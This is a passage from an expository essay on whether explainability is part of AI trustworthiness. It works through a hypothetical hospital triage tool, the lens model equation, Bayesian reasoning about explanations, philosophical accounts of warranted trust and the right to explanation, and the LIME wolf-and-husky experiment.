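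The calibration condition depends on the audience, so the app's explanation could be a warranted cue for Jessie but not for Eric. Liao and Sundar think a cue is likely to meet this condition if its users can and will examine it, or if it triggers no unfounded rule of thumb. Because nobody can examine everything, they suggest that designers make rules of thumb more reliable rather than eliminate them. For example, people's first impressions of a system tend to stick, so a designer can show them its performance figures when they first use it.

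Vendors who want to deceive pose a problem for the truthfulness condition. In response, Liao and Sundar draw on costly signalling theory, which biologists and psychologists use to explain why animals and people often send honest signals despite having reasons to cheat. A signal is reliable if those who lack the quality it indicates would find it too difficult to send. They argue that the AI industry should likewise favour "expensive" cues, such as certification, audit trails and thorough documentation.

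But they define expense as any investment of money, time or infrastructure, and this leaves out the difference in cost between good and bad vendors that makes a costly signal reliable. Suppose a certificate would bring a triage vendor $1 million in sales. A vendor with an accurate tool can pass the required hospital trial for $200,000, while a vendor with a poor tool would first have to spend $2 million repairing it. Only the first vendor gains by applying, so buyers can use the certificate to identify the accurate tool. Now suppose a polished display of reasons would bring in the same sales and cost either vendor $200,000. Both vendors would pay for it, so it wouldn't help buyers tell which tool is accurate.

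Liao and Sundar rank a user-friendly display of explanations as more expensive than a plain accuracy figure. That is probably true, but the display protects against deception only if it costs more to produce for a bad model than for a good one. Audits and endorsements meet this condition better because a poor system has more trouble earning them. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that costly cues could squeeze out small firms and that the industry needs a more nuanced account of expense before basing policy on it.

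### How people read cues

The Trustworthiness Assessment Model of Schlicker and colleagues describes more fully how people get from cues to a judgement. It adapts two theories of how people judge one another, Egon Brunswik's lens model and David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model. People cannot directly see whether a stranger is extraverted, so they judge from cues such as colourful clothes and how much the stranger talks. In Brunswik's model, a hidden trait shows up in many visible cues, and the observer combines them into one judgement, much as a lens focuses scattered light. A cue may be strongly linked to the trait but only weakly to the judgement, or the reverse.

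Schlicker and colleagues take from Funder four things that determine whether people judge a system accurately. The first is relevance, also called cue validity. A system's results on a task are usually a relevant cue, but a human-like manner may not be, since designers can give it to any system. The cue must also be available to the person judging, who has to detect it and utilise it, meaning interpret it correctly and give it the right weight. Research that Schlicker and colleagues cite suggests that lay people often give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale tests, and more to an early error than to a later one.

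All four have to go well, so the triage tool's reasons can fail in four ways. They may sound equally good for right and wrong recommendations. The hospital may have bought a version without them. They may be on a second screen that nobody opens on a busy night. Or a nurse may read them and be impressed mainly by their length. Research on better explanation methods addresses the first problem and does little about the other three.

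Schlicker and colleagues say the field of explainable AI aims to make relevant cues available, though they also allow that better explainability can change a system's actual trustworthiness.

Many of the cues people use come from other people. Schlicker and colleagues call a cue primary if it comes directly from the system and secondary if it comes from someone else's assessment of the system. The triage tool's recommendations and reasons are primary cues. A certificate, a manager's praise and a colleague's complaint are secondary ones. A certifier may rely on the designer's test report, a hospital manager on the certifier's label, and the nurses on the manager's praise. This saves everyone work, but each assessor applies their own standards and may pass on only part of what they know. A nurse could take a "trustworthy AI" label as proof of accuracy when the certifier cared mostly about data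 protection. Secondary cues can also be fraudulent, and Schlicker and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

The model also separates accurate assessments, which match the system's actual trustworthiness, from justified ones, which make proper use of the cues the person had. Suppose an overnight update corrupts the age field in the triage tool and nobody tells the nurse. The reasons on her screen look sensible and the tool's record is excellent, so her confidence is justified but inaccurate. Training her to be more sceptical would not solve the problem, because she needed a cue that nobody gave her. An assessment can also be accurate but unjustified, as when a nurse trusts a good tool because she likes its logo.

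### The lens model equation

Researchers use a mathematical version of Brunswik's model to find out where judgements go wrong. Suppose that a nurse rates how good each of several hundred triage recommendations seems to her, and that a panel of doctors later rates how good each one actually was. A researcher records the cues on the nurse's screen, such as the tool's confidence and the number of reasons it gave. In the form that Ledyard Tucker proposed in 1964, the lens model equation is:

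*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Every term is a correlation, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Term | Usual name | Meaning in this example |
|---|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | Achievement | How closely the nurse's ratings follow the panel's |
| *R*ₑ | Environmental predictability | How well the best weighted sum of the recorded cues predicts the panel's ratings |
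| *R*ₛ | Cognitive control | How well a weighted sum of the same cues predicts the nurse's ratings |
| *G* | Matching | How closely those two weighted sums agree, which shows whether the nurse weights the cues as they deserve |
| *C* | Unmodelled agreement | How closely the parts that the two sums leave unexplained agree, for instance because nurse and panel both noticed a patient's grey skin, which the researcher did not record |

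If *C* is zero, *r*ₐ cannot exceed *R*ₑ, so skill in reading the cues cannot make up for cues that contain little information.

The equation also shows how an explanation can make judgement worse. Suppose the nurse at first judges recommendations only by the tool's past accuracy for similar patients, and this cue correlates 0.6 with the panel's ratings. If she uses it with perfect consistency, *R*ₑ is 0.6, *G* and *R*ₛ are both 1, and her achievement is 0.6. The vendor then adds reasons whose fluency is unrelated to either the quality of the recommendation or the tool's past accuracy. If she gives fluency as much weight as past accuracy, *G* falls to about 0.71 and her achievement to about 0.42, even though she still has all the evidence she had before.

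The terms also help in choosing a remedy. With *C* at zero and *R*ₛ at 0.9, achievement is about 0.22 whether *R*ₑ is 0.3 and *G* is 0.8, or *R*ₑ is 0.8 and *G* is 0.3. In the first case, the hospital needs more informative cues. In the second, the cues are already informative, and the nurse needs training in how to use them.

Correlations don't depend on the overall level of the ratings. A nurse who rated every recommendation 20 points too high could still have an achievement of 1, because her ratings would rise and fall exactly with the panel's. Anyone who wants to know whether she trusts the tool too much has to check the level separately.

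### How much should an explanation change someone's mind?

Probability theory shows how much a single explanation should change a nurse's confidence that a recommendation is right. Suppose the triage tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. Without further evidence, she should be 80% sure that any one of them is right. The tool gives a persuasive explanation with some of its recommendations. How much that explanation should change her confidence depends on how often the tool gives one when it is right and how often it gives one when it is wrong.

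Suppose a tool gives persuasive explanations for 90% of its 800 right recommendations and 90% of its 200 wrong ones. That makes 720 right and 180 wrong recommendations with persuasive explanations, so 80% of them are right, the same share as among all 1,000. Her belief that a recommendation is right should therefore stay at 80%, however convincing she finds the explanation.

Now suppose that persuasive explanations accompany 90% of right recommendations but only 30% of wrong ones. Then 720 right recommendations and 60 wrong ones come with a persuasive explanation, so seeing one should raise her confidence that the recommendation is right to 720 in 780, or about 92%. The other 80 right recommendations and 140 wrong ones come without one, so not seeing one should lower her confidence to 80 in 220, or about 36%.

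The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds. The nurse starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the recommendation is right. She multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how often the cue appears with right recommendations divided by how often it appears with wrong ones. In the first case the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. In the second case it is 90% divided by 30%, or 3, so the odds rise to 12 to 1. Explanations for right recommendations are equally convincing in both cases, so measuring the value of explanations also requires knowing how convincing they are when the tool is wrong.

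In the second case, a missing explanation is more informative than a present one, since it changes the nurse's belief by 44 percentage points instead of 12. She can also make better decisions by following the tool when its explanation is persuasive and using her own judgement in the remaining 220 cases. This works better than always following the tool if she is right in more than 36% of those cases. If she is right in 70% of them, the total number of correct levels rises from 800 to 874. In the first case, the same approach would help only if she were right in more than 80% of the cases without a persuasive explanation.

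People do not usually know these percentages. A nurse who assumes that explanations work as in the second case, when they work as in the first, will be about 92% sure of each of 900 recommendations, 180 of which are wrong. Only experiments can show how well real explanations distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

The example also supports O'Neill's objection to pursuing more trust. In the second case, the nurse's belief rises to 92% for 780 recommendations and falls to 36% for 220, and the average is still 80%. If her initial belief was correct, informative explanations should raise her confidence in some recommendations and lower it in others, leaving the average unchanged. If a hospital finds that adding reasons has made its nurses more confident in almost every recommendation, either they trusted the tool too little before, or the reasons are persuading them without helping them tell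 which recommendations are right.

Even a tool that is no more accurate than a coin toss can be useful if it comes with an informative explanation. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-way classifier that is right half the time overall, and an explanation that reveals it is right more often for some groups than for others. Suppose it is right for 90% of adults and 10% of children, and there are as many adults as children. A user who knows this can accept its answers for adults, reverse its answers for children and be right 90% of the time. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends more on access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones than on its general performance.

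### Does trust follow trustworthiness?

Jacovi and colleagues also propose a way to test whether people trust a system because it deserves trust. They hold that people always trust an AI system to keep a particular "contract", such as giving correct triage levels or not discriminating by race. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract. A person's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness *causes* it, so that changing the system's ability to keep the contract would, at least in theory, change the trust.

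This definition requires more than correlation. A company with a large budget may produce both an accurate model and an attractive interface, so the two will tend to go together. But a user who trusts the model because of the interface would trust it just as much if the model got worse. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and performs as she expects. The example also shows the weakness in treating any expensive feature as a sign of quality, because the company may simply have had money to spend.

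To run the test, a researcher measures how much people trust a system, changes its real trustworthiness by damaging it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measures trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how far the trust is warranted. Liao and Sundar adopt the same idea to check their calibration condition, but note that such studies are expensive and that their results may not apply to other users and settings.

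To see what explanations contribute, a researcher could run the test on both the plain and the annotated triage tools. Suppose nurses rate their trust in the plain tool at 5.0 out of 7, and this drops to 3.5 after the researcher secretly scrambles some of the inputs. The annotated tool starts at 5.5 and, after the same damage, drops only to 5.2 because its reasons still sound sensible. The usual comparison, between the undamaged tools only, would show that explanations increased trust by half a point. The full test would also show that they made trust much less responsive to the tool's quality. If trust in the annotated tool instead dropped to 2.5, the reasons would have helped the nurses notice that something was wrong.

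The test requires people to risk something by using the system. Jacovi and colleagues argue that someone who risks nothing is not trusting the system, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They examined ERASER, a collection of seven datasets for research on explaining language-processing models. Only two or three involved tasks that take enough effort for people to depend on a model and have real consequences if the model is wrong.

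Even a strong response does not show that people trust a system the right amount. If trust falls from 6.5 to 4.5 when a tool gets worse, it has moved in the right direction, but it may have been too high both times. The test measures something close to what Lee and See call resolution. To measure calibration, a researcher still has to compare each level of trust with how well the tool performs.

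## Can explainability ever be part of trustworthiness itself?

On the cue view, explaining a system doesn't change how much trust it merits. Several philosophers disagree. Some hold that a system merits a person's trust only if that person has good grounds to believe it works, and explanations can supply such grounds. Others hold that institutions owe people reasons for decisions that shape their lives, which would make giving reasons part of an institution's integrity. Defenders of well-tested black boxes answer that a good enough track record makes explanations unnecessary.

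### Trustworthiness as justified belief

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, call a system trustworthy to a person in a given context if and only if:

- (a) the system works properly in that context, and
- (b) the person would be justified in believing that it does, if they came to believe it.

"Works properly" is deliberately vague, but it means more than meeting a specification. For example, a hiring system has to be fair even if nobody wrote fairness into its requirements. Condition (b) requires that the person would have good grounds for the belief, whether or not they hold it. A new system for detecting cancer might therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail, but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works.

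Kästner and colleagues proposed this definition because experiments had not consistently found that explanations increase trust. An explanation may not increase trust if people already trust the system completely, if it reveals a fault, or if people don't understand it. Kästner and colleagues argue that explanations can still make a system more *trustworthy* by satisfying condition (b), whether or not they increase trust.

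The fixed-behaviour test shows how far this supports the component view. Suppose a nurse joins a hospital that uses the plain triage tool, and she has no information about its accuracy. The tool works properly, but she has no grounds for believing that, so it is not trustworthy to her. If the hospital switches to the annotated tool, whose reasons make medical sense, she may gain such grounds. If she does, trustworthiness has changed even though the recommendations are the same.

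But the hospital could do the same with the plain tool by showing her that it recommended the right level for 9,100 of the hospital's last 10,000 patients. On this definition, the component of trustworthiness is having a justification available, and Kästner and colleagues describe explanations as only "one way" to give people a justification.

Testing can also meet ISO/IEC's requirement that trustworthiness be verifiable, but ISO/IEC doesn't specify who must be able to verify it. If an auditor can check the plain tool against hospital records, the tool arguably satisfies ISO/IEC's definition for everyone. Under Kästner and colleagues' definition, it may be trustworthy to the auditor but not to the nurse, who never sees the records.

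*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* also allows a system to be trustworthy in more than one way. It calls a system internally trustworthy when people can follow its reasoning and that reasoning agrees with human reasoning. External trustworthiness comes from how the system behaves in use, and is supported by rigorous evaluation and regulation. A patient who can assess neither may reasonably rely on a regulator's approval. The paper also discusses Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which suggested treatments that were too aggressive. A patient who saw it give one recommendation in line with medical guidelines would have had good reason to accept that recommendation, but not to trust the system with the next one.

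The routes are not always interchangeable in practice. A hospital with an unusual patient population may have no relevant test results during its first months with a tool, and a nurse on a night shift may have only the information on her screen. In such cases, explanations may be the only justification available.

Condition (b) has a weakness. Kästner and colleagues adopt an internalist notion of justification, on which, roughly, a belief is justified by the reasons available to the person who holds it. Suppose the annotated tool works well, but the reasons it gives misdescribe how it reached its recommendations, and the nurse can't tell. She may still be justified in believing that the tool works, and the tool would then meet both conditions thanks to a false explanation. Kästner and colleagues have accurate explanations in mind, but their definition doesn't require accuracy.

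A defender of the cue view can also object to condition (b) as a whole. When an excellent surgeon moves to a town where nobody knows her, it seems more natural to say that her new patients cannot yet tell how trustworthy she is than that she is not yet trustworthy to them. This is partly a dispute about words, but it affects what people can criticise when a vendor withholds all evidence about an accurate tool. They can call the tool less trustworthy if justification is part of trustworthiness, but otherwise they can fault only the vendor.

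### Explainable to whom?

If an explanation has to justify a particular person's belief, explainability depends on that person too. *Explainability Is Not a Feature* describes explainability as a relation that varies with people's roles, the decision and the risks, and argues that researchers are wrong to treat it as an intrinsic technical property of a model. It also warns that exhaustive explanations can undermine trust. Cheon (2025) argues that people who receive a decision need explanations so that their trust in it is warranted, while people who make decisions with an algorithm's help need them to keep their autonomy.

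The audience affects whether an explanation can succeed at all. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explaining as a search. The explainer has a network of *R* concepts, including the one that needs explaining, and the listener already knows *K* of them. To explain the new concept, the explainer has to find one that the listener knows and build a path from it. The explainer doesn't know which concepts those are, and so tries them one at a time. If every concept in the network connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is:

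*R* / (*K* + 1)

If the listener knows 19 of 100 concepts, the explainer needs 5 attempts on average. If the listener knows only 4, the average is 20. Every attempt takes time for both of them, and each failure gives them reason to think they have less in common than they had hoped. They may therefore be right to give up even though a shared concept exists and both are honest and eager to succeed. Truong and colleagues conclude that people must sometimes rely on trust because explanation isn't feasible. They regard this as a poor substitute, since someone who merely trusts a conclusion cannot adapt it or pass it on properly.

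The model leaves out much of real conversation, such as the listener's questions, which can direct the search. But it raises a problem for a strict component view. If a system had to be explainable to a person to merit that person's trust, the triage tool could be trustworthy to a doctor and untrustworthy to a frightened patient with only ten minutes, even if it served them both well.

### Trust as a reason to stop checking

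Ferrario and Loi (2022) conclude in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that explainability may contribute to the public's trust in the people who use an AI system, but that it does not contribute to users' trust in the system itself.

Their argument depends on defining trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. They distinguish three forms. In simple trust, a person relies on a system without monitoring it and has no belief about whether it is trustworthy. In reflective trust, the person believes it is trustworthy but may still monitor it. Paradigmatic trust combines this belief with a lack of monitoring. A physician may have good reason to stop checking a system after using it many times, learning its error patterns and discussing its logic with the engineers. Praise from colleagues or a pleasant interface is not a good reason to stop.

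On Ferrario and Loi's account, explainability fosters trust if and only if it helps to justify the belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief then leads the person to monitor the system less. They also require the trust to be warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, meaning that the system's trustworthiness causes the trust.

They think explainability fails both requirements when a physician trusts an AI system. Explanations do not measure reliability, and developers have established ways of measuring it without them. Explanations may help engineers find and repair faults, but it is the repaired model's tested reliability that justifies relying on it. A physician who uses explanations properly, to decide which outputs look suspicious, is monitoring the system and so, by definition, not trusting it.

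*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* describes a similar conflict between attitudes. Explanations are useful only to people who examine them critically, but trusting a system involves putting questions about its reliability out of mind. The paper suggests that some people might examine the explanations while others trust the system.

Ferrario and Loi's proposal for the public does roughly this. Their example is an experienced dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. She knows that the system is more accurate on average than physicians like her, so she hesitates to overrule it. But an explanation highlights the parts of the image that contributed most to the system's answer, and they are far from the lesion. This gives her a good reason to follow her own judgement. The explanation doesn't make the system more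 reliable, but it may make the pair of system and dermatologist, which Ferrario and Loi call the AI-user dyad, more reliable. They write that the public can trust AI only if it can trust some users not to trust AI fully. Patients who know that physicians can catch errors in this way have a reason to trust the pair.

A patient might equally be reassured to learn that developers had used explanations when testing a system that works alone. Ferrario and Loi reply that the patient should rely on the test results, since an opaque model that has succeeded on many varied cases deserves more confidence than an explainable one tested on few. They treat a physician working with an AI system differently because comparable results for individual physicians hardly exist, and hospitals would be unlikely to publish them. They call explainability "a meaningful proxy for reliability" when such results are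 missing.

A proxy is a cue, so even here the public would be using explainability as evidence. But explanations can also add to the pair's ability, much as good lighting adds to a surgeon's, which they can't do for the model alone. They do so only if they help the dermatologist catch errors, and Ferrario and Loi accept that only experiments can show whether they do.

Their argument about users is less secure because it depends on the definition of trust. Mayer and colleagues' definition allows monitoring, so a nurse can trust a tool in their sense while reading every explanation. Even under the stricter definition, reading explanations could reduce the total amount of checking. Suppose a nurse with the plain tool spends 240 seconds rechecking each recommendation. With the annotated tool, she spends 30 seconds reading the reasons and rechecks only the one recommendation in five whose reasons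 look odd, so her average falls to 78 seconds. She is justified in checking less if odd reasons accompany most of the errors. Whether they do depends on the particular tool and its users, not on how trust is defined.

### Is a good record enough?

Reliabilists about AI hold that people can be justified in relying on a system because it reliably gives good outputs, even if nobody can explain them. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) recounts a 2019 argument by the bioethicist Alex John London that medicine has often used treatments without understanding why they work, and that patients suffer if hospitals choose less accurate systems because they are easier to explain. If an opaque tool detects 90 of every 100 heart attacks and an explainable one detects 80, a hospital that chooses the explainable tool will miss ten more. But Buijsman notes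 that empirical studies have not found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so hospitals may not often face this choice.

Durán and Jongsma developed the position more fully in 2021 under the name computational reliabilism. They hold that a doctor can be justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right because the system that recommended it is reliable. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe the evidence this kind of reliability requires. It includes technical performance, such as error rates and data quality, but also how well a system embodies established scientific knowledge and how its outputs fare when other researchers scrutinise them.

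They illustrate the role of scrutiny with a system from BenevolentAI, which identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for the effects of COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the system became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. The debate improved the grounds for using the system's output without anyone having to examine the system's inner workings.

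In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) accepts that explainability is plausibly necessary for some kinds of trust, but argues that those kinds are not appropriate for AI and that the appropriate kinds don't require it. One possible way to distinguish these kinds is by whether the trust depends on the other party's goodwill. Someone who trusts a friend cares about the friend's motives, but a triage tool has no motives. If trusting the tool means only expecting it to perform well, its record seems to be the right kind of evidence.

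Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan holds that an opaque system is not an appropriate object of trust, while Baron thinks that "a sound inductive basis" is enough. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. Peters adds in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that drawing conclusions from past cases always carries some risk of error, even in science done entirely by humans, so uncertainty about an opaque system is not a special objection to AI.

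### Flaws that a good record can hide

An inductive basis is sound only if future cases resemble past ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. He argues that such errors are hard to anticipate because nobody can explain the general behaviour of these systems well enough to see their shortcomings.

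Explanations might reveal problems that testing misses. Suppose a vendor tested a triage tool in a hospital where most patients who arrived by ambulance were seriously ill and most others were not. A tool that relied mainly on how patients arrived might recommend the right triage level as often as one that relied on their vital signs, so the vendor's accuracy figure would not distinguish them. But in a town where few people own cars and patients with sprained ankles call an ambulance, the first tool would put those patients ahead of stroke patients who arrived by taxi. A faithful explanation could expose the problem before the tool was used there.

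A reliabilist can answer that the vendor should have tested more widely. It could have tried the tool in a second hospital, or changed "ambulance" to "taxi" in some patients' records and checked whether the recommended levels changed. The second test doesn't require looking inside the model, yet Durán and Pozzi classify this technique, called sensitivity analysis, as a way of making a model transparent. In this case, there is little difference between testing a system and explaining it.

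Reliabilists can also appeal to expert knowledge. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly distinguished photographs of criminals from those of other people with about 95% accuracy. They say one could call it reliable on this basis but could not trust its outputs, because sentencing people for the shape of their faces would violate their rights. According to Buijsman, computational reliabilism wouldn't count the system as reliable in the first place, since experts know that faces do not indicate criminality. On either view, critics who know that the system's only input is a photograph can reject it without an explanation of how it turns the photograph into an answer.

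Explanations can also have hidden flaws. In an example from Durán and Pozzi, a model classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, even though he had capital gains of $14,000 and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. A method that measures how much each input influences the model's output attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, not to his country of origin. This would reassure someone who suspected discrimination, but only if the method was right. Checking it with another explanation method raises the same question about that method, and so on without end, which Durán and Pozzi call the transparency regress. The obvious way to stop the regress is to test how often an explanation method is right, which means relying on the method's record.

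Computational reliabilism has difficulties too, and Durán and Pozzi name two. First, a system that tells a patient with cancer that she is healthy can still be reliable overall, but it is unclear whether her physicians may keep relying on it as before. Second, people rarely have all the relevant evidence of reliability, and they can give too much weight to the few pieces they have.

Buijsman adds that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people decide when to follow it. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without AI assistance and 53.9% with it. The AI system was right 86% of the time, but participants mostly kept their own answers when it disagreed. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters. Those helped by a system with 85% accuracy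 did worse, and put in less effort, than those whose system was 75% accurate. Both results are reasons not to judge a decision aid by its accuracy alone. They do not show that explanations would have helped, since other remedies, such as training, might work as well.

The debate between reliabilists and their critics gives little support to the component view, whichever side is right. If an explanation reveals that a triage tool relies on ambulances, that reliance is the defect, and the explanation is valuable as evidence of it. The two sides mostly disagree about how good that evidence is and whether tests can replace it.

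### What institutions owe to the people they decide about

Research on explainable AI has mostly examined what explanations are and how to build them. In *Explanation and agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen observe that it has paid much less attention to why AI decisions should be explainable and whether people have a right to an explanation. Such a moral right would give the best support to the view that explainability is part of trustworthiness, because the right would be based on what people are entitled to rather than on what explanations reveal about accuracy.

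In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) gives the example of IMPACT, a teacher evaluation system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 and used to help decide which teachers to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why their colleagues had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

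Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on an interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to represent their interests to those who make the rules, plan their behaviour around the rules, and hold decision-makers accountable for mistakes or unfairness. This interest is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, such as courts and many employers. It supports a right only if explanations are also necessary to protect it and do not burden others too much, and Vredenburgh argues that they meet both conditions.

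The part of this argument about planning doesn't depend on the system making errors. Even if IMPACT had identified the weakest teachers perfectly, a teacher who didn't know what it rewarded could not have changed her teaching in time to keep her job. Better results from testing IMPACT would not have solved her problem, so testing cannot replace explanations here as it can when the aim is to justify a belief about accuracy.

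Vredenburgh writes about legitimacy and fairness, but her argument extends to integrity. If an institution owes people reasons, then giving those reasons is part of acting with integrity and not merely a sign of it, just as repaying a debt is part of being honest with money.

This integrity, however, belongs to the institution. The right is a claim against decision-makers, and Vredenburgh thinks they owe people an account of the rules behind a decision and the grounds for those rules. She says that the right does not depend on anything unique to algorithms. Her other main example is Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and finally execute a man without telling him the charge.

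A hospital could therefore meet this obligation with the plain triage tool if it published its triage rules and its nurses assessed patients themselves and told them the reasons for their triage levels. Another hospital could buy the annotated tool and never pass the tool's reasons on to patients. The first hospital would have more integrity in this respect, although its tool explains less.

Buijsman similarly argues that people may use an opaque system for support as long as they can explain the final decision without referring to it. He advises against letting such a system largely replace human decision-making, with people only checking its outputs. If a tool effectively sets the triage level, the hospital can justify that level only by explaining how the tool reached it, so the hospital's integrity requires the tool to be explainable.

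Buijsman's solution requires some honesty from the staff. If a nurse accepts level 4 because the tool recommended it, but tells the patient that the reason was his steady pulse, she hasn't told him what produced the decision. She satisfies the patient's claim only if her own assessment affected the level.

A model may also be unable to give the right kind of reasons itself. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that explaining a decision by someone's reasons assumes that they have recognisable concerns and beliefs, which black-box models lack. An attribution score is better understood as describing a cause. A low oxygen reading may have caused the triage tool to raise its estimate of risk, but a person has to say that low oxygen is a good reason for treating someone sooner. *Justifiability and AI* draws a related distinction between the reasons that motivate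 a decision and the reasons that count in its favour, and defends justifiability as a worthwhile goal separate from explaining how a model works.

According to a summary by the research group MINT, Karlan and Kugelberg's *No right to an explanation* (2025) argues that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations can sometimes be morally important. The claim that the right is unnecessary is most plausible where people have another remedy. A patient who can have a doctor reassess her at once may not need to know why the tool placed her at level 4. The claim is less plausible for the teacher, who needed to know the criteria before anyone judged her by them.

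### What divides the positions

Suppose that a vendor removes the reasons from the annotated triage tool and changes nothing else. The positions imply different answers about what has become less trustworthy:

- For Kästner and colleagues, it is the tool, but only to people who have no other good grounds for believing that it works.
- For Ferrario and Loi, it is the nurse and the tool as a pair, if she now catches fewer errors. The tool itself is as reliable as before.
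- For reliabilists such as Durán and Jongsma, it is nothing, provided that the other evidence of reliability is good.
- For Vredenburgh, it is the hospital, if it can no longer give patients the reasons it owes them.
- For Fan, it is the tool, whatever its record.

Now suppose the nurse has seen good test results from her own hospital, she catches as many errors as before, and the hospital still gives patients honest reasons for their levels. Only Fan would still have grounds to call the tool less trustworthy. The others disagree about whether having evidence is part of deserving trust or only part of recognising what deserves it, and about whether people are trusting a model, a model with its user, or an institution. But none of them needs the model's own explainability to be part of its trustworthiness. Anyone arguing that it is would have to name something that a person is entitled to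 expect from the model itself and that no test, competent user or accountable institution could provide.

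## What can explanations reveal about a system's competence and intentions?

Explanations can reveal a good deal about a system's abilities, but much less about its makers' intentions. If the triage tool reports that low oxygen raised a patient's estimated risk, it describes how the model got from her data to a level. This is evidence about the tool's ability, and sometimes about whether it treats patients by acceptable principles. It doesn't show why the vendor built the tool or whom the vendor wants it to serve.

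| Information about the triage tool | Bears mainly on | Inference it supports | Where the inference breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Ability | The tool relies on signs of illness, or on a shortcut | Sensible reasons can accompany a wrong level |
| Similar earlier cases | Ability | The tool has handled patients like this one | The cases may differ in something the tool ignores |
| Confidence score | Ability | The nurse should double-check this recommendation | The score may be wrong too |
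| Counterfactual | Ability, integrity | A patient of another age or sex would have had a different level | A stand-in such as postcode can have the same effect unnoticed |
| Stated purpose | Benevolence | The makers claim to serve patients | Any vendor can claim this |
| Training objective | Benevolence | The makers optimised the tool for patients' needs, or for income | The tool may have learned something else |
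| Conflicts of interest | Benevolence, integrity | The makers have a reason to favour someone other than the patient | Having a reason is not the same as acting on it |
| Admitted faults | Integrity | The vendor reports facts that hurt its sales | It may admit small faults and hide large ones |
| Independent audit | All three | The tool's behaviour matches the vendor's claims | The audit may miss the problem |

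### Ability: the classifier that looked for snow

The classic example of an explanation used as evidence comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions of any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, such as a photograph with some patches hidden, and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple model to those changes. For a photograph, the explanation consists of the patches with the largest weights in the simple model.

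The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight predictions were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

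The classifier's record was the same both times, so the students had learned something about it beyond its score of eight out of ten. Their trust fell, as it should have for a bad classifier. But the experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and a second look might have been enough to change some students' minds. It also had no good classifier for comparison. If explanations lowered trust in good and bad classifiers alike, they would be poor evidence about either.

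Another experiment in the same paper did include a better and a worse classifier. Both learned from newsgroup posts to distinguish texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. Such posts contain giveaways such as authors' names, and the researchers removed many of these before training one of the classifiers.

| Accuracy | Trained on the original posts | Trained on the cleaned posts |
|---|---|---|
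| On other posts from the same newsgroups | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| On web pages about the two subjects | 57.3% | 69.0% |

A buyer who compared only the newsgroup scores would have chosen the classifier that did worse elsewhere. When online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, most picked the better one. Similar workers then marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, each spending under four minutes a round. After three rounds, that classifier did much better on the web pages. It became more trustworthy because the researchers retrained it, not because it had become easier to follow.

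Explanations are better at exposing incompetence than at establishing competence, because some faults are hard to recognise even when an explanation reveals them. If an explanation shows that a classifier identifies wolves by the snow in the picture, the fault is obvious, since everyone knows that snow is not part of a wolf. A nurse could just as easily object to a triage tool that relied on how patients arrived. She would find it harder to notice that a tool gave a fast pulse twice the weight it should, because a fast pulse is a sensible reason for concern.

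Ribeiro and colleagues describe an image classifier that gave a wrong answer for a sensible reason. It mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and the explanation highlighted the fretboard. They say this increases trust in the classifier by showing that it does not act unreasonably. That is a fair judgement of the classifier in general, but a user who accepted "electric guitar" because of the fretboard would still be wrong.

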